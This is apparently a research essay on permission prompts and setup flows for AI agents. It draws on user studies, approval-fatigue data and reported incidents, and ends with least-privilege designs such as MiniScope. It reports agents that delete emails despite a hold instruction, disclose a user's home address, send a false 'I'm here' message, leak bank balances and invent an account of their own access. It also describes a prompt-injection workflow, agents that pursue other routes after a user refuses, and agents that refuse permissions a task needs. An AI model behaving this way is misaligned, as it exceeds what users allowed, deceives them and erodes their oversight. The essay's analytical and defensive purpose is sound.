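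The best agents may already have lower rates than these. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and companies have released stronger models since July. All of these tests use shops, news sites and similar pages, so it is still unknown how often an agent would accept too much while setting up another agent.

The cause of failure that Yang and colleagues identify does apply to setup screens. An action can be right for the task and still have a result that the user never authorised, because of options already selected on the page. Paying is the correct last step of a purchase, but not while an unwanted warranty is in the basket. Pressing "Continue" is the correct way to finish a setup screen, but it also accepts every ticked box.

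Before the agent takes such a step, their defence examines the page, compares the likely result with the user's request and changes the selection. In the tests with one dark pattern, it cut the designs' success rate from 29.5% to 4.5%. An agent with a check like this could grant less than a hurried person would, since it can check the fourth screen as carefully as the first. It would need Nora's preferences, though, and "bring my things across" doesn't specify whether to include her API keys.

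Nora's instruction is the last human decision behind whatever the new agent does with those keys. She gave it during migration, which fits the claim about timing. But she never saw a screen, so she did not accept anything suggested on one.

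## Do people understand permission questions, and does asking them protect them?

A permission question protects users only if they read it, understand what they would be allowing, and refuse when they should. Researchers studied these steps on phones and in web browsers long before AI agents were in use, and some of the same problems have turned up again with agents.

### Phones and browsers

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested Android's original all-or-nothing permission list with an internet survey of 308 users and laboratory sessions with 25. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, though the paper also describes a "notable minority" who noticed the warnings and understood them fairly well. In the laboratory, 42% of participants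 did not know that permissions existed, according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012).

People who accepted an app's list of permissions at installation often disliked how the app used them. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded when apps used protected resources, then interviewed them. At least 80% would have blocked one or more requests, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Accepting the list was therefore poor evidence that someone wanted what it permitted.

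After Android began requesting its riskier permissions while apps were running, users could refuse one and keep the app. Cao (2020) recruited 1,780 people in ten countries and recorded for 30 days how often they granted and denied these requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*, the version published the following year, reports that people were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected, which suggests that they do distinguish between requests when asked in context. They denied requests that came with an explanation about half as often as those without one. This finding is harder to interpret because the app's developer writes the explanation and can make a bad request sound reasonable.

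Agents that operate a phone through its screen have to answer the same permission requests. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested such agents on requests for permissions their task needed and on requests they should have denied or deferred. Some models granted many of the requests they should have denied or deferred. Telling the agents to check whether the task required the permission cut those grants substantially for the permissive models, but it also led models from OpenAI and ByteDance to refuse some permissions the task needed.

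Browser warnings had a better record than install screens. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For security certificate warnings, they clicked past a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. Most people evidently can heed a warning, but how many do depends heavily on its design and on what it warns about. An agent's approval questions are in a worse position than any of these warnings because they come far more often than malware warnings and most concern something harmless.

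### Rules in advance, or one approval at a time?

The fullest test of agents' permission questions on ordinary users is Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which used the simulated day of 18 actions described earlier. Yan recruited adults in the United States through a research panel on 4 and 5 August 2026, excluded software industry workers, and analysed data from 113 participants. The scripted assistant sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and tidied up after the trip. The user's stated goals required 11 of the 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

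Everyone saw the same plain description of each action they had to decide on, with the recipient, amount or data involved. The designs differed in how permission worked:

- Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With an automated reviewer, a model had judged every action beforehand. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, of whom there were 44.
- Under standing rules, 35 people first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Nothing was preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a question.

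| | Per-action approval | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than those who approved each action (by 20.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and those with the automated reviewer (by 14.5 points, 3.2 to 25.8). Out of seven unwanted actions per person, about 1.4 and 1.0 more went through, respectively. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all of the required actions under each design, so the groups that blocked more did not do so by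 refusing everything.

The automated reviewer in this comparison never blocked anything, which makes the comparison easy to misread. It correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the task needed.

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" in all four categories. For private information, 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", even though "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Before participants wrote their rules, Yan had asked each of them about two examples from every category. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "automatically" to both examples in a category or "never" to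 both, but they wrote the matching rule in only half of those cases.

The rules therefore referred 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to participants for approval, blocked 31 and let 15 run. Participants approved 133 of the 199, so most of the 148 overreach actions that went through had a person's approval just beforehand. Yan concludes that "ask" only looks like a cautious middle option, because it neither stops an action nor permits it.

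### Why did people with rules approve more?

The difference arose because people with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than either other group. For instance, 74% of those the assistant asked let it read their private messages, compared with 35% under per-action approval. Postponement alone can't explain the result, because people under per-action approval had every decision postponed and still blocked more.

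Part of this gap is due to selection, since anyone who had chosen "never" got no question, which left a more willing group to answer. But selection can't explain the 60% of all overreach that went through under standing rules, because that figure includes everyone's rules as well as their answers. The number of questions can't explain it either, since the group with the automated reviewer answered almost as many. People who had just written rules may have taken each question as a sign that the system was working and that whatever reached them was legitimate, but this is a guess, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

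Yan can rank the three designs but can't attribute the ranking to any one feature, because the designs differed in who made the first decision, when they made it and how much it covered, and one group did an extra task before the day began. The categories were also too broad. A rule about sending had to cover both a message to a roommate and a public post about travelling, so "ask" may have been a sensible answer.

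Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. The gaps were larger in the original random sample (25.0 and 19.0 points), but only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

A more basic doubt is whether these approvals were mistakes. The script defined overreach by the assigned task, and people may have welcomed some of it. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Participants also lost nothing by approving a $12 insurance policy, since no real money or mail was at stake. Still, some approvals contradicted people's own earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules had answered "never" to a matching example before the day began but was later asked anyway. They approved 24 of those actions. They may have changed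 their minds once they saw the particular case, or just pressed "Allow" without much thought.

Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most overreach. A vendor that measured only how users felt would not have noticed that design's failure.

### What the question leaves out

Yan's participants read plain-English descriptions of actions that could each be judged alone, but real permission questions often lack both advantages. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient,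 and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the question shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information. They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and compared four versions of the question. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

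| What the question showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better questions clearly can change people's answers. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. Harmful approvals were an adjusted 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People with the best version still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and the study assumed that the stated consequences were correct. A real product would need software to work out the consequences, and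 the study's software missed about a tenth of the violations in a separate test.

The better questions also take twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, Nora would spend over an hour a month on them if her agent asked only about its 120 consequential actions, and 11 hours if it asked about all 1,200 actions.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect can backfire, too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. According to Hossain and colleagues, the interface that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

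When an agent asks for confirmation may matter as much as what it asks, though the evidence here concerns convenience, not safety. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on long tasks, and 81% preferred to confirm its progress along the way instead of only at the end. They also finished about 14% sooner that way, presumably because an early mistake no longer ruined all the later work.

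Programming agents often ask for permission by showing the user a line of code. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files or could have done so. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In another, Codex showed a dense one-line program that would edit a file outside the project folder, and offered not to ask again about the editing command it used.

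### Fatigue or preference?

Yan's participants answered at most 18 questions, in under two and a half minutes, so approval fatigue probably had little effect on their answers. Under per-action approval, each answer took about eight seconds. At that rate, Nora's 1,200 monthly approvals would take more than two and a half hours, rather than the 100 minutes assumed earlier.

Programmers have the longest experience with approval prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, the same share said they skimmed requests, and a fifth (20.6%) said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found the requests much alike, and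 said "after that, I stopped caring". Another described approving requests without much thought while hurrying to meet a deadline.

Salerno and colleagues argue from this that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or time pressure, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. This applies to any agent that learns rules from past answers, including one that uses the permission prediction Wu and colleagues proposed. If Nora approves 40 calendar changes in a row without reading them, an agent that learns from her clicks would conclude that she wants calendar changes to go ahead without being asked. The agent may be right, but it can't tell that from approvals she gave without reading.

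About three-quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. More than half (58.9%) said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information, which is the first thing many consumer agents request. But these are self-reports from volunteers, who may have had stronger views than most. Self-reports probably also understate how often oversight lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people used AI day to day, and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

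Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and he could not tell whether that approach was consistent with his refusals. Developers build agents to look for alternatives after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected to one command but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

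### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. The newer post interprets the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it sees. The two products ask about different things, but on these figures people refuse more often than the automated reviewer does, so the problem would lie in which requests they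 refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

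This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with agents. Its obvious weakness is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful with their own files at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Neither effect explains the fall from 17% to 5% within the sessions. Part of that fall might come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve quickly get through more of them.

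The results look inconsistent with Yan's, where people refused 60% of overreach, until one compares how often a bad request came up.

| Test | Requests that deserved refusal | Who answered | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 34 people outside the software industry | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 20 volunteers | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 20 volunteers | 76% |
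| Anthropic, dangerous command | 1 per session | 1,053 paid testers | 14% |

The rarity of bad requests is a plausible reason for the gap, but the tests also differ in their participants, wording and stakes. People who find a problem every second or third time have reason to keep checking. Users of a real agent that behaves well get little practice at refusing. Laboratory studies with many bad requests probably overstate how much per-action approval protects people in ordinary use.

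Reviews of finished code show a slower drift of the same kind. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines were 22% less common in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

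The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers also have less to comment on when code is better, so this pattern is weaker evidence of habituation than they suggest.

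Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about before the work starts, while a permission request interrupts the work with a command the user may never have typed. Apparently, people don't approve everything an agent proposes, and whether they can answer the question matters a good deal.

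### Switching the questions off

Many users turn off permission prompts. In the file-damage study, users had let the agent run without asking in 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review. Some of these 80 reports also involved an uninformative prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice to the number of prompts users would otherwise have to answer, which could reach hundreds in one session.

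We can't determine from these reports how much protection the prompts give. When a prompt stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody files a report, and nobody knows how many people ran agents without prompts and came to no harm. Failures by the model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, both more often than failures in user review. Of the 290, 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. In these reports, review failed more often because no one was asked than because someone gave a wrong answer.

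Users often switch off the prompts, according to developers' usage figures. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands in advance, usually one broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff let Codex run every command that began with "python". One employee had permanently allowed the command that starts a second copy of Codex with no approvals.

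The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% after about 750 sessions. Growing trust, better models and fatigue would all produce this pattern. Whatever the reason, users who loosened their settings did so after seeing the agent work, so their decision was better informed than one made on the first screen.

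An automated reviewer is a compromise, and both companies now promote one. With OpenAI's reviewer, Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within the agent's permitted workspace and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, which left three questions for the user.

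Asking fewer questions could make each one matter more, but Yan's results give little reason to expect that people would read three questions more carefully than 720. Her automated reviewer cut the questions from 18 to 10 and kept all the important ones, yet people refused no more of the overreach than they did under per-action approval.

The reviewers also make mistakes. An early version of Claude Code's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called the reviewer an improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked each action. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the later 89% block rate still leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked, though he agreed that constantly clicking "OK" was never going to keep people safe.

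### When a neutral choice postpones the decision

Yan's rule screen is close to the active choice that would test the thesis, because it covered most consequential actions and preselected nothing. Each of the 35 people with standing rules faced 13 actions in the four categories, 455 in total. Their rules required a question for 381 of these (84%), allowed 32 without one and blocked 42. At the same rates, Nora would get about 100 questions a month for the 120 consequential actions her agent takes. Eight actions would run without a question, and 11 would be blocked.

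The claim about timing fails for these people. For 90% of the overreach that went through, the last human decision came at the moment of action, and for only 10% did it come at setup. The claim about acceptance also fails, because the setup screen proposed nothing and most people used it to keep their options open. If products asked neutral questions at setup, most users might grant little power at that stage.

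They might then grant it a few hours later, one click at a time. The participants with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. The later questions do lead people to refuse some actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. But postponing a decision at setup doesn't necessarily improve it if the person then makes it in eight seconds while half paying attention.

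Yan's simulated day also resembles a user's first day with an agent, when the questions are still new. The figures from Claude Code suggest that, over months, many people would tire of answering and switch to a more permissive setting. That switch, perhaps made weeks after setup, would be their last decision about thousands of actions. The thesis doesn't account for decisions like this, which are neither part of setup nor approvals of individual actions.

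Vendors have begun to make that switch for users. Anthropic used the 97% approval rate and the test with 1,053 people to justify a new default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start with the automated reviewer unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, which many people who don't work in software use. Someone who installs one of these apps and changes nothing will answer far fewer questions than Yan's participants did, and may be safer as a result. They will also have made their last decision about most of what the agent does at setup, by keeping a default they may not have noticed.

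## What harm and what benefit follow from broad access at setup?

Most of the evidence on permission questions comes from experiments in which participants had little to lose. In 2026, several people publicly described what happened after they gave an agent access to their own mail, messages or money. Some of these accounts are detailed enough to trace the damage to a particular permission.

### An emptied inbox

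Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to look through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue told it to stop, but she couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

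Yue blames compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction shortens an agent's record of a conversation that has grown too long. If the shortened record left out her condition, the agent would have continued the task without it. Nothing outside the model seems to have enforced the condition.

She had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access to the inbox. If she had granted only that, the agent could have listed every email it would delete without being able to delete any.

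Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, advises people to "start narrow" and expand access as the agent earns trust (*Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?*, The News International, 2026). Yue had done roughly that, running the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it behaved well, before connecting the real one. If she is right about compaction, the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault.

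Her last decision before the deletions therefore came weeks after she started using the agent. This counts against the claim that people grant power at setup, although connecting a second inbox is much like a small setup.

### A buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Muse made a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address when asked, and arranged a pickup. The buyer arrived late at night. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit, but Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

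At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and Meta was still investigating on 28 September (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). According to a later EconoTimes article, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws partly on the Guardian's reporting, Robb had allowed Muse to answer Marketplace messages under a standing setting but expected to be asked again before anyone visited. If that is right, Muse had permission to send the message, but Robb hadn't realised that the permission covered giving out his address.

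An agent with permission to reply to buyers can send them a home address as well as "yes, all the keys work." Meta's Sentinel, which should refer sensitive actions to the user, apparently either classed the message with the address as routine or didn't check it.

Robb could have had Muse draft replies for him to send, which would probably have prevented the visit. But he had brought in Muse to avoid the bargaining. Answering a single question before Muse disclosed his address would have taken him much less effort. The claim that he was at home was a separate error, because it was false regardless of what he had permitted.

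### A bank balance in Slack

In late September, *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), could now connect to users' bank accounts. Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his account. About a week after the report, he wrote that an agent had posted his balances and a breakdown of his expenses in his company's Slack under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes screenshots in which the bot writes that it was at fault and offers to delete the post if it is still up.

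Grok Bot lets one person run several bots, each with its own job and memory. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the cloud computer that Mac's bots shared. According to Cursor's guide, *Work with Grok Bot*, every bot on an account can use every connected app, browser session and saved sign-in. Each bot has its own screen, but Cursor warns that the screens are not security boundaries.

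Each connection makes sense by itself. A bot that tracks spending has to read the bank account, and a bot that helps at work may have to post in Slack. Once both connections exist, either bot can read the bank account and post in Slack. Mac may never have seen a screen for approving the combination.

VelvetShark, who reviewed Grok Bot after 67 jobs, ran eight bots on one computer. If someone with eight bots connects ten services and each bot needs two of them, the work requires 16 pairings of a bot with a service, but sharing every connection with every bot creates 80. Connecting each bot separately would take 16 sign-ins instead of ten and would remove the 64 pairings that no bot needs.

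In Grok Bot, a colleague's bot already has to ask before it uses someone else's accounts, so a similar boundary between one person's own bots looks feasible.

Asking for approval before posting could also have prevented the leak. Cursor advises users to require approval for sending and publishing in recurring jobs, and to back safety limits with approvals and review rules instead of relying on a bot's memory. The advice about memory would also have helped Yue.

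### Cases with less evidence

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission. Meta disputed this. The developer Manton Reece tested the claim on his own Mac and found that macOS stopped his program from reading the message database unless he had granted it Full Disk Access, which gives a program access to most of the computer's files. When he tried to reach the database through another program, macOS asked for confirmation. Reece (2026) explains in *Muse privacy and trust* that Muse had also invented its first account of how it got the messages. Aten may have granted access and forgotten, or something else may have happened, and Reece doubts that anyone can now find out.

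Other users have given agents the login details for their bank accounts. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that large American banks have found unauthorised agents in customers' accounts, some attempting actions the customers did not appear to have requested. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the banks are blocking such agents while they explore controlled forms of access. An agent with the password can try anything the customer could do, because OAuth's scopes do not limit it.

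The News International also reports that Muse has sent unrequested emails at least once. Meta says Muse asks before it sends email, and the article gives too little detail to explain the discrepancy.

### Would narrower access have prevented the harm?

| Case | What the user had granted | Likely cause | Would narrower access have prevented it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Enough access to delete mail | Agent error, with no enforced check | Yes, read access would have been enough | Inference |
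| Robb's address | Standing permission to answer buyers | Missing check, then a false message | Probably, but Robb would have had to send the replies | Inference |
| Mac's balance | Bank and Slack, for every bot | Shared connections and agent error | Yes, if only one bot could use the bank connection | Inference |
| Aten's messages | Disputed | Unknown | Yes, if Muse read the database directly | Reece's test on another Mac |
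| Bank logins | The customer's password | Unclear | A read-only connection would stop transfers | Inference |

None of the accounts of Yue, Robb and Mac describes an attacker. But an attacker who took control of such an agent through prompt injection would have had the same access and a reason to use it.

In all three cases, asking the user to approve the harmful step could have worked as well as narrower access, if the user read the request. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so removing access that a task never uses is safer than relying on approval requests. Yue could have gotten her suggestions with read access alone, and Mac would have lost little by keeping his bank account away from the bots that used Slack. Only Robb would have had to give up much of what he wanted from the agent.

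As with the reports of damaged files, we can't tell from these cases how often agents do harm. Yue, Robb, Mac and Aten all work in technology or write about it, and all had an audience. Three of the problems were also easy to notice, since Yue was watching as her emails disappeared, Robb's buyer turned up in person, and Mac's post was in a channel his colleagues used. But if an agent sends a private detail to a stranger who never replies, the user may not find out.

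### People who never saw the setup screen

Robb's buyer had not agreed to deal with an agent. He waited about 20 minutes, EconoTimes reports, and left without the keyboard.

A connected mailbox exposes far more people, because it includes everyone who has written to Nora over the past ten years. None of them saw the screen on which she connected her agent. Agents perform better the more they know about a user, and perhaps also about the user's friends, family and colleagues (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*), so Nora and the vendor both have a reason to let the agent learn about the people who write to her. Data from 3.9 billion Meta users could feed the memory of Meta's Muse agent, according to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), though Muse may have learned about far fewer people.

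Refusing to use an agent offers little protection. Suppose 5% of people connect their mailboxes to an agent. Omar doesn't, but he regularly writes to 40 people. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them has connected a mailbox is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, the researcher Rosanna Bellini warns that connecting a joint account, or one a parent holds for a child, can reveal a spouse's or child's finances without their consent.

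People who send messages have never controlled what recipients do with them. Nora could always forward an email, and her mail provider already stores it. But an agent gives another company access to the text and can act on a message before Nora has read it. Sometimes this helps the sender. TechRadar's reviewer had missed one message, and the person who sent it got an answer because Muse found it.

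### What users get in return

Dan McAteer connected Grok Bot to Freshdesk, a customer support program, and set up a bot that checks for new tickets every fifteen minutes. He writes in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (2026) that he only had to log in through a browser. The bot makes 2,880 checks in a 30-day month. If McAteer had to approve each one, at eight seconds apiece, he would spend more than six hours a month on approvals and would probably give up on the bot.

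The sharing that exposed Mac's balance is also useful. According to xAI's *Grok Bot*, bots share files and logins, so one can take over another's work without a new setup. Daily Dose of DS compares this to an office with one set of keys, where handing over work takes no extra effort but everyone shares the consequences.

Narrow access can also make tasks fail. In the phone experiment described earlier, some agents refused permissions their task needed after researchers told them to be more careful. Restrictions may also lead users to set up broader access. X blocked logins from VelvetShark's Grok Bot computer, apparently because it was in a data centre. VelvetShark got past the block by installing Tailscale, which joins devices in a private network, on both the bots' computer and a personal Mac. The bots could then reach X, but their computer was now linked to VelvetShark's Mac.

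Veronica Rivera, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told reporters that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that both the help and the risk depend on which keys. This is a good argument for granting the access a task requires, but not for granting more, such as the ability to delete, which Yue's agent had while it was making suggestions. Some tasks need less access than people might expect. Sullivan, for example, booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account.

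Disconnecting an account doesn't recall the data an agent has already received, which weakens the case for granting broad access at first and withdrawing it later. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told reporters that an agent connected to a credit card takes in all the card's past transactions within seconds. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, keep the information they have already received when a user stops them from sharing memory with ChatGPT. Deleting a Grok bot can leave its sign-ins on the shared computer, so if Mac had deleted only his finance bot, his other bots might still have been able to use any bank login it left there.

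### Do users accept the trade?

Some users know they are taking a risk. TechRadar's reviewer, Robb, called himself a guinea pig, but he accepted only the general risk of trying a new product. If he thought Muse would ask first, he can't have accepted the risk that it would invite a stranger to his home without telling him.

*I'll Wait* (Gruber, 2026) reports that Muse spent a full week as the most popular app in Apple's iPhone store. It adds that Meta promoted Muse heavily on Instagram and Facebook, and that other apps have topped the chart and then faded. The ranking shows that many people wanted to try an agent, but it doesn't measure how many connected a mailbox or whether they were glad they did.

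Gruber tried the iPhone app but wouldn't let Muse control his Mac or use his email, because he wouldn't let a stranger do so either. The developer Michael Tsai doesn't trust xAI or Meta with his data, but guesses in *Grok Bot* (2026) that most people "will throw caution to the wind" to get results. If many users behave like Gruber, download figures greatly overstate how much power people have given their agents.

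## How should setup and migration flows be designed?

Yue's agent could delete mail although she had asked only for suggestions, and Mac's work bot could use a bank connection it didn't need. Both agents had this access before any task required it. A flow can avoid this by granting less access at the start, but the user then has to answer more questions later, and people answer badly when there are many.

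### Waiting for the first task

Suppose Nora finishes setup without connecting any accounts. When she types "move Thursday's dentist appointment", the agent finds that it needs her calendar and opens the connection screen with her request still visible. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol already recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more later.

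The evidence for this comes mostly from phones. Android users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected, so people evidently judge a request by what they are doing at the time. It is less certain that they would do the same with an agent. Requests made partway through a task also delay work that runs while the user is away. If an agent starts at 2 a.m. and finds at 2:05 that it needs the calendar, it has to wait until the user wakes up and approves the request. It can avoid many of these delays by planning the whole task first and asking for everything at once, but not those that depend on what it finds along the way.

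Delaying a grant doesn't by itself make it narrower. If Tuesday's connection screen requests every scope the connector supports, Nora grants the same access she would have granted on Monday.

### Computing the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that works out how little access a task requires and then holds the agent to it. It works in six steps:

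1. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation which scopes permit which methods. A method is a single operation, such as listing messages. Gmail has 79 methods and ten scopes in the study's data, and Google Calendar has 37 methods and 17 scopes.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope that permits everything another one does, and more, counts as broader.
3. The agent submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call.
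4. A solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that permits every call in the plan. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it permits.
5. If the user hasn't granted those scopes yet, MiniScope asks, and the user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow".
6. MiniScope checks each call against the user's answers. The agent holds only a token for the session and never sees the user's real credentials.

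In step 4, x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) · x(v), on the condition that each call has at least one selected scope that permits it.

Because scopes overlap, choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more methods than choosing scopes for the whole plan, though it would be simpler. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one scope. Suppose a plan contains two calls. The narrowest scope for one permits five methods, the narrowest for the other permits six, and a third scope permits eight, including both calls. Choosing a scope for each call separately would grant up to 11 methods, whereas the solver selects the third scope and grants eight.

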